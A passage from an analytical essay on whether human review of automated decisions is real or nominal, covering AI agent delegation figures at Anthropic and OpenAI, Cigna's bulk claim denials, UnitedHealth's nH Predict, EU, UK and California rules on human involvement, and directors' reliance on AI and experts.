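The session records show how quickly that boundary was moving. The table compares February with August 2025.

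| Measure | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions Claude took without human input (average) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session (average) | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Share of sessions on design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| Share of sessions on building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |

People were therefore delegating more and stepping in less, as expected from the argument. The figures do not show whether they were supervising badly. Better models need fewer corrections, and the tasks had become harder on average, so fewer messages may mean Claude was making fewer mistakes.

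Some staff worried about a version of Bainbridge's problem, which the study calls the "paradox of supervision". One employee worried less about losing the ability to write code than about losing the ability to use AI safely. Some solved problems without Claude to keep up their skills. Others thought the worry was misplaced, including one who admitted to losing skills but said they could come back if needed. AccComp's accountants did regain theirs, but it took about two years. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, though they were getting better answers from Claude and learning faster.

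Anthropic lists several weaknesses in the study. Staff chose whether to take part, and their answers were not anonymous, so they may have exaggerated how useful the company's own product was. They also had to remember how they had worked a year earlier. Nobody tested how well they could program or review code without Claude, so the study documents a fear of deskilling but does not show whether deskilling has happened.

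More recently, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of new models but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. OpenAI said that people were still central to the work.

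Uneven results like these affect which skills people keep. OpenAI's engineers still have to write or repair most of the code that runs finished models, so they get plenty of practice. They have less reason to watch training runs themselves, although the agents get about a fifth of these monitoring tasks wrong. If an agent misses a fault, the person who should catch it may not have watched a run closely for months.

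People also have less time to review each piece of AI work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work by September. If a researcher spends two hours of an eight-hour day checking the agents' work, each day of that work gets about 39 minutes of review. That may be enough if the agents test their own results well, but it leaves little time to redo anything by hand.

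OpenAI published the 3.1 figure on the same day as a warning from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argued that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had released a new model three days before the warning. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did too might act this way, but so might one that wanted to look cautious without giving anything up, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart.

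## Insurance doctors who approved refusals in bulk

Skilled reviewers can still fail as a check if their employer gives them no time to use their skill. The best-documented example comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former staff to describe a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

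When a patient has a test, the clinic sends the insurer a bill with one code for the test and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's software checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of acceptable reasons for that test. If it is, Cigna pays. If not, the claim joins a batch for refusal, and a company doctor, called a medical director, signs the whole batch electronically. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told reporters. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

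One of the patients, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, had bone pain and took a $350 blood test, which confirmed that he was deficient in vitamin D. Cigna told him that the test was not "medically necessary" in a letter signed by a medical director who had refused about 121,000 claims in two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect", but declined to answer further questions. In a statement on its website, Cigna describes PxDx as simple code matching, with no AI or algorithms, that speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says the software pays 94% of these claims automatically and medical directors review the rest. It adds that patients have already been treated by then, and that clinics in its network should not bill them for a refused claim.

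The 94% figure is compatible with the 300,000 refusals. If those refusals were the other 6%, Cigna handled about five million such claims in the two months and paid 4.7 million of them. But Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, pointed out that the company had been paying these claims before it had PxDx. Most claims may well have gone through quickly, but PxDx added the refusals.

### How much time the doctors had

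The table shows how long 300,000 refusals would take at different speeds, assuming a full-time doctor works about 320 hours in two months.

| Time per refusal | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 16 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 156 |

The doctors may have reviewed some claims carefully despite the short average review time, but not many. If they had spent all 100 hours on ten-minute reviews and no time on the other claims, they would have read 600 files, or one in 500.

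Three doctors accounted for about 264,000 of the refusals. The one who signed van Terheyden's letter would have had less than ten seconds for each claim even if she had done nothing else for two months. Nothing suggests that these doctors had lost their medical skills, and neither retraining nor a warning about automation bias would have given them time to read a file. Cigna would have needed far more doctors or far fewer refusals for each file to be read.

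Very short review times are strong evidence that oversight is nominal, but longer ones do not prove that it is meaningful. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no documented deficiency, although one could hardly have been documented without a test. Seven months after van Terheyden took the test, an outside doctor read the records and found it justified, and Cigna paid.

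### Why a doctor still had to sign

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna could not let the software send the refusal letters by itself. But former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse screens the claim and a medical director reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for a cheap test cost less than refusing it.

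Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the design of PxDx, had helped build a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. With his team's list, Cigna could save money by refusing claims it had previously paid without review. In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage, and it went on to do so. Officials had estimated that the change would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If an ordinary review cost $200, reviewing those claims properly would have cost about $3.6 million. A doctor had to sign each refusal, so the refusals made financial sense only if the doctor spent almost no time on each.

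Muney defends the system as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, including some for care that could harm patients. Many of the refusals may have been correct. Cigna cites research that vitamin D tests do not improve treatment for patients without particular diagnoses. *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, an article in the trade publication RACmonitor, calls van Terheyden's case a poor example, although its writer has little doubt that insurers refuse claims they should pay. Spending ten minutes of a doctor's time on a claim for a cheap test may also be wasteful when the rule is clear.

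That is a reasonable argument for letting software refuse some claims openly. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, already rejects wrongly coded bills automatically, though ProPublica reports that it does not automatically reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna says that a clinic can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code and have it paid automatically, so the original problem in such cases may have been paperwork. If van Terheyden had received a letter saying so, he would have known what to fix. Instead, his letter said "not medically necessary" above a doctor's signature, which gave the impression that someone had considered his case.

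One former official who helped conceive the programme said that some executives thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it. Managers then sent each medical director a monthly scorecard showing how fast he or she had cleared PxDx cases. In the automation experiments with students, being accountable for accuracy brought a benefit that being accountable for speed did not.

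### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna had promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and it argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the insurance plan.

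The ruling concerns what the plan means. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the judge did not find that Cigna's doctors had spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six patients, including the one the case is named after, had not been through PxDx. Cigna had shown that every PxDx refusal generates a particular letter and that these three had no such letters, and the patients offered no contrary evidence.

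In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to decide whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an algorithm. It also denied the allegations about bulk refusals. By August 2026 only two named patients remained in the case, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

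### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person closest to an automated system can protect it in a similar way, by taking the blame when it fails despite having had little control over it. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose control room gave them misleading information about the reactor, and the pilots of Air France 447. News reports focused much more on their mistakes than on the design and management decisions behind them.

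Cigna's medical directors were in a similar position in some ways. They signed the letters, but other people wrote the list, and former employees said the doctors did not see patient records. ProPublica published the names and refusal totals of three directors. However, a pilot in a failing aircraft may not understand what is going wrong, whereas a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds knows she has not read them. The doctors had the medical knowledge to object, so they bear some responsibility, even if they might have lost their jobs for objecting.

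The doctors have not taken most of the blame, either. The California lawsuit names Cigna companies as defendants, not individual doctors. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. PxDx also took a long time to become public. The refusals were individually small and accumulated for years before reporters explained the whole process.

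The doctors' signatures seem to have protected the executives before anyone complained, whereas a crumple zone works after a crash. The signatures allowed Cigna to treat each refusal as a doctor's decision, an argument it later made in court. The lawsuit does not name the executives who designed and approved the process as defendants either, so the company will pay if the patients win. Elish's term therefore describes the doctors' lack of control better than it describes where the blame has gone.

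### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care. His estate sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool in place of doctors.

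UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool that helps people plan care. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve coverage but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who must review each patient's clinical information individually. If those doctors had no other duties, they could spend half an hour on each of roughly 440,000 cases a year, but whether that is enough time depends on how many cases they receive.

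The main problem may be how cases are chosen for review, rather than how long doctors spend on them. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, cites internal documents, first reported by the medical news site STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Staff who missed it risked discipline. Potter is a former Cigna executive and a prominent critic of the industry, and no court has ruled on the target. If the account is right, a coordinator who thought a patient needed 25 days when the tool projected 20 had a personal reason to refer the case for possible refusal. Even if the doctor then reviewed it carefully, the tool would already have influenced which patients came under review and when.

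Personnel records could help show whether this happened. UnitedHealth objected to handing over its records on staff pay and discipline, calling them irrelevant. In March 2026 a judge ordered it to disclose internal records on whether the tool was designed to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. An earlier ruling had narrowed the case to whether UnitedHealth broke its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Under Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

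### Newer rules

When Cigna's patients sued, California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issues to refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary. Another California law, SB 1120, took effect in January 2025 and requires the clinician to consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. It also bars AI, algorithms and "other software tools" from refusing care as medically unnecessary, so Cigna's insistence that PxDx is not an algorithm would matter little.

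Since 2024, federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that UnitedHealth sells to older people, have required insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 goes further by requiring a medical director to review each refusal on grounds of medical necessity individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

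Signing 50 refusals in ten seconds would be hard to defend under any of these rules. But none of them sets a minimum review time or limits how many cases a doctor may handle. State insurance laws also generally do not cover employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. A regulator could still start by dividing the doctors' working hours by the number of refusals they signed, and Cigna's monthly scorecards contained one of those two figures.

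### What appeals reveal

Critics often cite successful appeals as evidence that insurers' refusals are wrong. The figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers and for UnitedHealth come from Potter, who took those for UnitedHealth from the lawsuit. Cigna's figures come from a congressional letter that ProPublica reported on, and they cover its Medicare Advantage plans, not PxDx. The last column is the product of the two before it.

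| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2023 | 12% | just over 80% | about 10% |
| Cigna, Medicare Advantage | about 20% | about 80% | about 16% |
| UnitedHealth, nH Predict (alleged) | 0.2% | 90% | about 0.2% |

The "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict covers only refusals that patients appealed. If 100,000 patients received refusals, 200 would have appealed and 180 would have won. The other 99,800 refusals could have been nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for refusals in general. But many people with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal, or may not know that they can.

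The outcome of an appeal is also an imperfect measure of whether the refusal was right. An insurer may reverse a refusal because the clinic has sent a missing document, but the first decision may have been reasonable given the information available then. It may also uphold a bad refusal, as Cigna did at van Terheyden's first appeal. Patients do not appeal against payments, so appeals don't show how often the insurer paid claims it should have refused.

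High reversal rates are still a good reason to investigate, especially when they continue for years. Low appeal rates don't show that refusals were correct. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal, so even if all 300,000 refusals had been wrong, its executives could have expected appeals against only 15,000 of them. To estimate how many refusals were wrong, they could have asked independent doctors to read a random sample of the refused claims. Reading 600 files at ten minutes each would have taken 100 hours, the same time Cigna's doctors spent refusing all 300,000 claims.

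## What the law counts as real human involvement

Whether a doctor decided each case, as Cigna claimed, depends on what counts as deciding. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California have each tried to define this for a much wider range of decisions than insurance claims. A hypothetical case shows how their definitions differ.

A logistics company buys an AI system that scores its 1,200 warehouse workers on speed, sick days and supervisors' ratings, and lists the 60 with the lowest scores for dismissal. A regional manager spends four hours one afternoon reviewing the list. She has had an hour's training on the system and may remove any name. She spends 15 minutes on each of ten personnel files, which leaves less than two minutes for each of the other 50 workers. For those 50, she looks only at the score and a one-line reason. She approves all 60 dismissals. Six workers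 are on the list only because the system counted parental leave as slow work, and she doesn't notice any of these errors.

EU and UK data protection law and California's privacy rules impose special duties when a machine makes a decision like this without enough human involvement. The EU's AI Act applies even when a person is fully involved, and it requires human oversight.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that employers use to decide on promotions and dismissals. An employer could not avoid these duties by pointing to a manager's involvement. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples of high-risk systems, including a tool that ranks job candidates for recruiters who are free to override it, and a ride-hailing platform where people formally oversee drivers' pay but an algorithm sets it in practice. The Commission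 also counts a tutoring platform's permanent deactivation of a tutor's account as "termination".

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
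- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The employer, as the "deployer", has its own duties under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and, before using it on workers, tell them and their representatives.

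The manager in the example has the authority. Her hour of training may or may not be enough, and a lawyer could argue that four hours for 60 dismissals is not "necessary support". But the Act leaves employers free to organise their own resources, and neither article sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. Article 14 is also about what the overseer can do, so a manager who could have overridden the system but never considered it is hard to fault under that article alone.

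Lawmakers required an actual check in one situation, when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing or border control where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The provision on automation bias has a similar limit. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). A provider can put a warning on the manager's screen, but her employer decides how many names she has to review in a day. And in the experiments Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, instructions did not prevent automation bias.

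These duties do not yet apply to her afternoon. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

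### When a score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers the dismissals. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented.

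The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having somebody approve whatever the machine produces. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this riskier in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but treated the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

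The court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, people like OQ would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

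If the logistics company's supplier calculates the scores and the company nearly always follows them, the supplier's ranking may therefore be the decision, and the manager's approval would not change that. But the argument is weaker if the company runs the system itself. The CJEU was worried about a gap between separate organisations, and a company that produces its own scores can be made to explain them. In that case, a court would have to consider whether the manager had really decided anything.

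Her record of 60 approvals out of 60 would count against her, but not conclusively, because a careful manager would also approve the whole list if every name belonged there. The ruling applies where someone "draws strongly" on a score, but it sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

If the dismissals did count as solely automated, the company would have to show that automating them was necessary for the employment contract or that workers had freely agreed to automated dismissal, and few courts are likely to accept either claim.

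Article 22 may still change. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, originally included a proposal to weaken it. The campaign group EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states had removed the proposal from a draft of their first compromise text. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they had agreed a negotiating position on the package.

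### The United Kingdom's "meaningful" involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Article 22. The Act's section on automated decisions has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about a person. Ministers can also make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful.

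The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained the test in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
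- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no meaningful human involvement. Having designed the system does not count as meaningful involvement either. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

By these criteria, the manager was probably involved in the ten dismissals where she read the file. The other 50 are doubtful, because she never looked at the data behind the score. In one ICO example, a human resources manager warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from the clocking-in system, which the ICO considers meaningful involvement. But lateness is a single fact that a manager can check in a minute. A score that combines speed, illness and other people's opinions takes longer to assess.

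The ICO has no minimum review time, but it has long treated constant agreement with the AI as a warning sign. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's earlier view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers also had to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding it. A company that told its manager to deliver 60 dismissals by the end of the day would struggle to meet that condition.

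UK law is more lenient than EU law about solely automated decisions. A company may generally make them if it tells the people affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply when a decision uses sensitive information such as health data. Because the logistics company's system counts sick days, the 50 doubtful dismissals would probably need each worker's explicit consent or another narrow justification. If the system ignored sick days, the company could go ahead with the ordinary safeguards, even if the manager reviewed the cases no more carefully.

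The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The manager would pass this test for all 60 dismissals even if she had approved the whole list in one minute.

Employers may not realise that they are failing the ordinary test. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many had described their tools as supporting human decisions, when in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. Thirty employers are too few to show how common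 this is across the country. The ICO plans to use its guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

### California's exemption for human review

California's privacy agency, the CPPA, regulates technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the rules exempt decisions with human involvement. For the exemption to apply, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must review and analyse it alongside other information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision.

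Earlier CPPA drafts were broader. One also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, which would have included the manager's ranking however carefully she read the files. Another (CPPA, 2024) gave the example of a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss. Under the final wording, whether such a tool is covered depends on what the person does with its output.

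The manager can probably interpret the scores, and she can change the decision. She also weighed other information for the ten workers whose files she read, so those dismissals are probably exempt. For the other 50, she had only the score and a one-line reason from the same system. The company might attach an AI-written page about each worker and argue that she had weighed that too. That might satisfy the wording, but it would do less to help the six workers on parental leave, because the page could repeat the system's mistake.

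If the exemption applies, the company avoids the duties on automated decisions. Otherwise it must tell workers in advance that it will use the system, explain its use on request, and let them opt out or appeal to a person. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The table compares the results for the 50 workers whose files the manager did not open.

| Law | What it requires of the reviewer | Status in December 2026 | Likely result for the 50 |
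|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Competence, training, authority and support | Applies from December 2027 | No breach yet; later, a dispute about training and support |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Enough involvement that the decision is not "solely" automated | In force | Probably unlawful if the ranking counts as the decision |
| UK data protection law | Meaningful involvement in each decision | In force | Probably solely automated, and restricted because of the sick days |
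| California privacy rules | Ability to interpret, actual review with other information, and authority | Compliance due in January 2027 | Probably not exempt, so notice and opt-out or appeal rights apply |

The exemptions give companies a reason to add a reviewer, which is useful only if the reviewer improves the decisions. Suppose one employer has tested its system on thousands of past cases and lets it decide alone, while another has never tested its system but has a manager read every file. In California the first employer has more duties, even if it makes fewer mistakes. This is defensible, because people facing dismissal may want somebody to hear their side whatever the error rate. But a company that mainly wants the exemption will provide as little human review as it can, as Cigna appears to have done.

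All of these rules protect individuals from decisions about them. Their tests of human involvement do not cover the decision to cut 60 jobs in the first place, close the warehouse or buy a competitor. If a board makes such a decision on an AI system's advice, the relevant law is mostly the law on directors' duties.

### Directors who approved the wrong accounts

Australia's best-known case on this subject did not involve AI. In September 2007 the directors of Centro, a group that owned shopping centres, approved annual accounts that contained large errors. According to the law firm Cooper Grace Ward, the group had listed about $1.5 billion of current liabilities as non-current and had failed to disclose guarantees of about US$1.75 billion for an associated company's short-term debts. Another Centro trust had failed to disclose about $500 million of current liabilities.

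A current liability is one that a company must normally pay within a year. A company that owes $1.5 billion next spring needs to find the money or persuade lenders to extend the loan, but if the debt is due in five years, there is little immediate danger. Investors reading Centro's accounts would have thought the group was much safer than it was, shortly before the credit crisis made borrowing very difficult.

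In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia considered how far directors could rely on management and experts. The directors had competent staff and an outside auditor, but neither the staff nor the auditor had corrected the accounts. Mondaq's *The Centro decision* reports that Justice Middleton nevertheless found that all eight people the regulator sued had breached their duties: the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the chairman and five other non-executive directors.

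His reasoning depended on the directors knowing about the missing debts well, or on the fact that they should have. According to Johnson Winter Slattery's *The Centro decision*, the court found that each director would have noticed the omission by considering the accounts carefully with that knowledge in mind. Directors needed to understand what "current" and "non-current" meant, but they did not need an accountant's expertise. According to Mondaq's summary, directors must apply their own minds to the accounts, and relying solely on others is no excuse.

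The directors also argued that the information had been lost in an enormous pack of board papers. Clayton Utz's *What does the Centro case mean for directors?* quotes the judge's reply that "a board can control the information it receives". He said directors might need to take more time if there was a lot to read. He accepted that volume and complexity might excuse a failure to read less significant documents properly, but not a failure to read the financial statements properly.

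The penalties were mild. In a later judgment, the court fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the chief financial officer from managing companies for two years. The non-executive directors received no penalty beyond the declaration that they had broken the law.

Directors who use AI to summarise their board papers could reasonably cite the judge's distinction. A summary of a routine report on office leases is probably acceptable, but a summary of the annual accounts would be a poor substitute for reading them. If the accounts put a debt in the wrong category, an AI summary might repeat the error.

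AI could also have prevented the mistake at Centro. A director could ask it to compare every loan mentioned in the past year's board papers with the draft accounts and list any differences. It would do this faster than a director checking by hand, and perhaps more reliably. This would support the duty, because the director would still be checking the accounts against another source.

Depending on AI for information makes the duty harder to fulfil. Centro's directors could have caught the error because they had other knowledge of the group's debts. A director who learns about the company only from AI summaries may read the accounts line by line and find nothing odd. By the court's reasoning, this would not necessarily be a defence, since directors are responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew.

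### Whether AI can be an expert

Delaware, where more than half of the largest American companies are incorporated, gives directors more explicit protection when they rely on others. Section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on "any other person" if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the person's professional or expert competence.

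The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court considered a board that had approved the sale of its company after a two-hour meeting. The directors had no valuation of the company and had relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who had not read the merger agreement. The court held that the talk was not a report they could rely on, because the chief executive was largely uninformed about the deal. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the court added that shareholders could defeat the protection by showing, for example, that directors had not relied on the expert or had chosen the expert carelessly.

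An AI system probably does not qualify as an expert under this wording, because it is not a "person" in law. But if a chief financial officer presents an AI-written valuation as her own opinion, the directors are relying on her, which does qualify. The directors might also argue that an AI report saved in the company's files is a company record, although a court might be reluctant to let a company protect any output just by saving it.

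An officer who has examined the valuation and can defend its assumptions gives the board an informed human opinion. If she has only forwarded it, her position resembles that of the chief executive in *Van Gorkom*, and directors who know this would struggle to show that they relied on her in good faith. Section 141(e) protects directors, so she could not use it herself for decisions she makes as an officer.

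One argument for changing the law to recognise AI directly is that AI is easier to test than an investment bank. Directors choose a bank largely on reputation, and few banks publish how often their valuations turn out to be right. If AI proved more accurate, it would be odd to protect only the directors who followed the bank.

A human expert can lose a licence or a reputation for careless advice, and directors can question the expert about what the advice leaves out. Directors can question an AI system too, but its answers may sound just as convincing when they are wrong, and its supplier may have disclaimed responsibility in the contract. If legislators extended the protection for directors who rely on experts to cover reliance on AI, they could make it depend on tests of the system on similar decisions. Those tests would give a measurable meaning to "selected with reasonable care". For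 acquisitions, however, the company would need to make sure that the system had no prior information about how the past deals turned out.

Directors who lose this protection are not automatically liable. Delaware courts generally do not second-guess business decisions unless directors were grossly negligent, disloyal or acting in bad faith, and most large companies have also exempted their directors from personally paying damages for carelessness. A board that accepted a bad AI valuation after an honest discussion would therefore probably face little risk from a lawsuit, so the law gives it only a weak incentive to check the valuation.

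Australian law is stricter on paper. Section 189 of the Corporations Act presumes a director's reliance on an employee or expert to be reasonable only if the director relied in good faith and independently assessed the advice. A director who has lost the skill to assess a valuation would struggle to meet the second condition, whether a banker or an AI system produced the valuation.

Delaware directors also have to make a good-faith effort to find out what is happening in their company. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but according to the shareholder who sued, the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. A board today could satisfy much of this duty with an AI system that reads every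 inspection report and reports problems to it. But the duty requires an honest effort to have a reporting system, so a board could meet it without knowing how many serious problems the AI misses.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court treated reliance on AI much less generously. It dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. In one, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities were invented. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even when someone else used the AI. It compared this responsibility to that of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work.

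The court also said that managing partners and heads of chambers, the groups in which English barristers work, must take practical and effective steps to make sure their lawyers comply. In future cases, judges would ask whether they had. The ruling concerns lawyers' duties to the court, so it does not decide what company directors must do. But until someone has tested the AI on the kind of decision a board is making, the comparison with a trainee suits the board better than the comparison with an expert. The trainee comparison assumes that the person in charge can still recognise a trainee's mistakes.

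### Procedure and results

Most of these tests concern procedure, and a company could meet all of them with a reviewer who catches none of the AI's mistakes. The AI Act is largely about whether the reviewer has the means to oversee the system, while the UK and California tests also depend on what the reviewer does with each case. Delaware's rule concerns how directors chose their advisers and whether they relied on them honestly.

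SCHUFA comes closer to measuring results, because the court considered how often a low score led to a refusal. The ICO's concern about reviewers who routinely agree with the AI is similar. But the rate at which reviewers agree with the AI doesn't show how many of its mistakes they catch. Suppose a second manager reviews the same list of 60, with the same six mistakes, and removes six names at random. On average she would save 0.6 of the six workers listed by mistake and keep 5.4 workers whom the company had sound reasons to dismiss. A third manager removes five of the names listed by mistake and one that was listed correctly. Both managers agree with the AI 90% of the time, but the second's detection rate is 10% on average and the third's is 83%.

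Of these, Centro comes closest to testing whether people catch errors. The court asked whether directors who read the accounts properly would have noticed a particular mistake, and found that they would. But it considered a single mistake, after the damage was done. A director who read carefully but missed a subtler error would probably not have broken the law. If the accounts had been correct, nobody would have noticed that a director had never read them.

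Lawmakers have practical reasons to base rules on procedure rather than results. A regulator can check whether a manager had training and opened a file, but often cannot tell which dismissals were wrong. A rule based on results could also punish a careful reviewer for bad luck, especially one who reviewed only a few cases. These reasons are weaker for an employer that makes thousands of similar decisions a year, because it could have a sample independently re-examined, as Cigna could have done.

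The six workers on parental leave might still get their jobs back under discrimination or unfair dismissal law, where the reason for a dismissal matters as well as the procedure. But they would first have to find out that the system had counted their leave against them, and the manager who approved their dismissals could not have told them.

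## How to tell real oversight from nominal oversight

Most of the organisations in the earlier cases counted on people to catch a machine's mistakes or take over from it, but had never measured whether those people could. The table compares five of these cases and leaves out the experiments on managers, which were too short to show any recovery.

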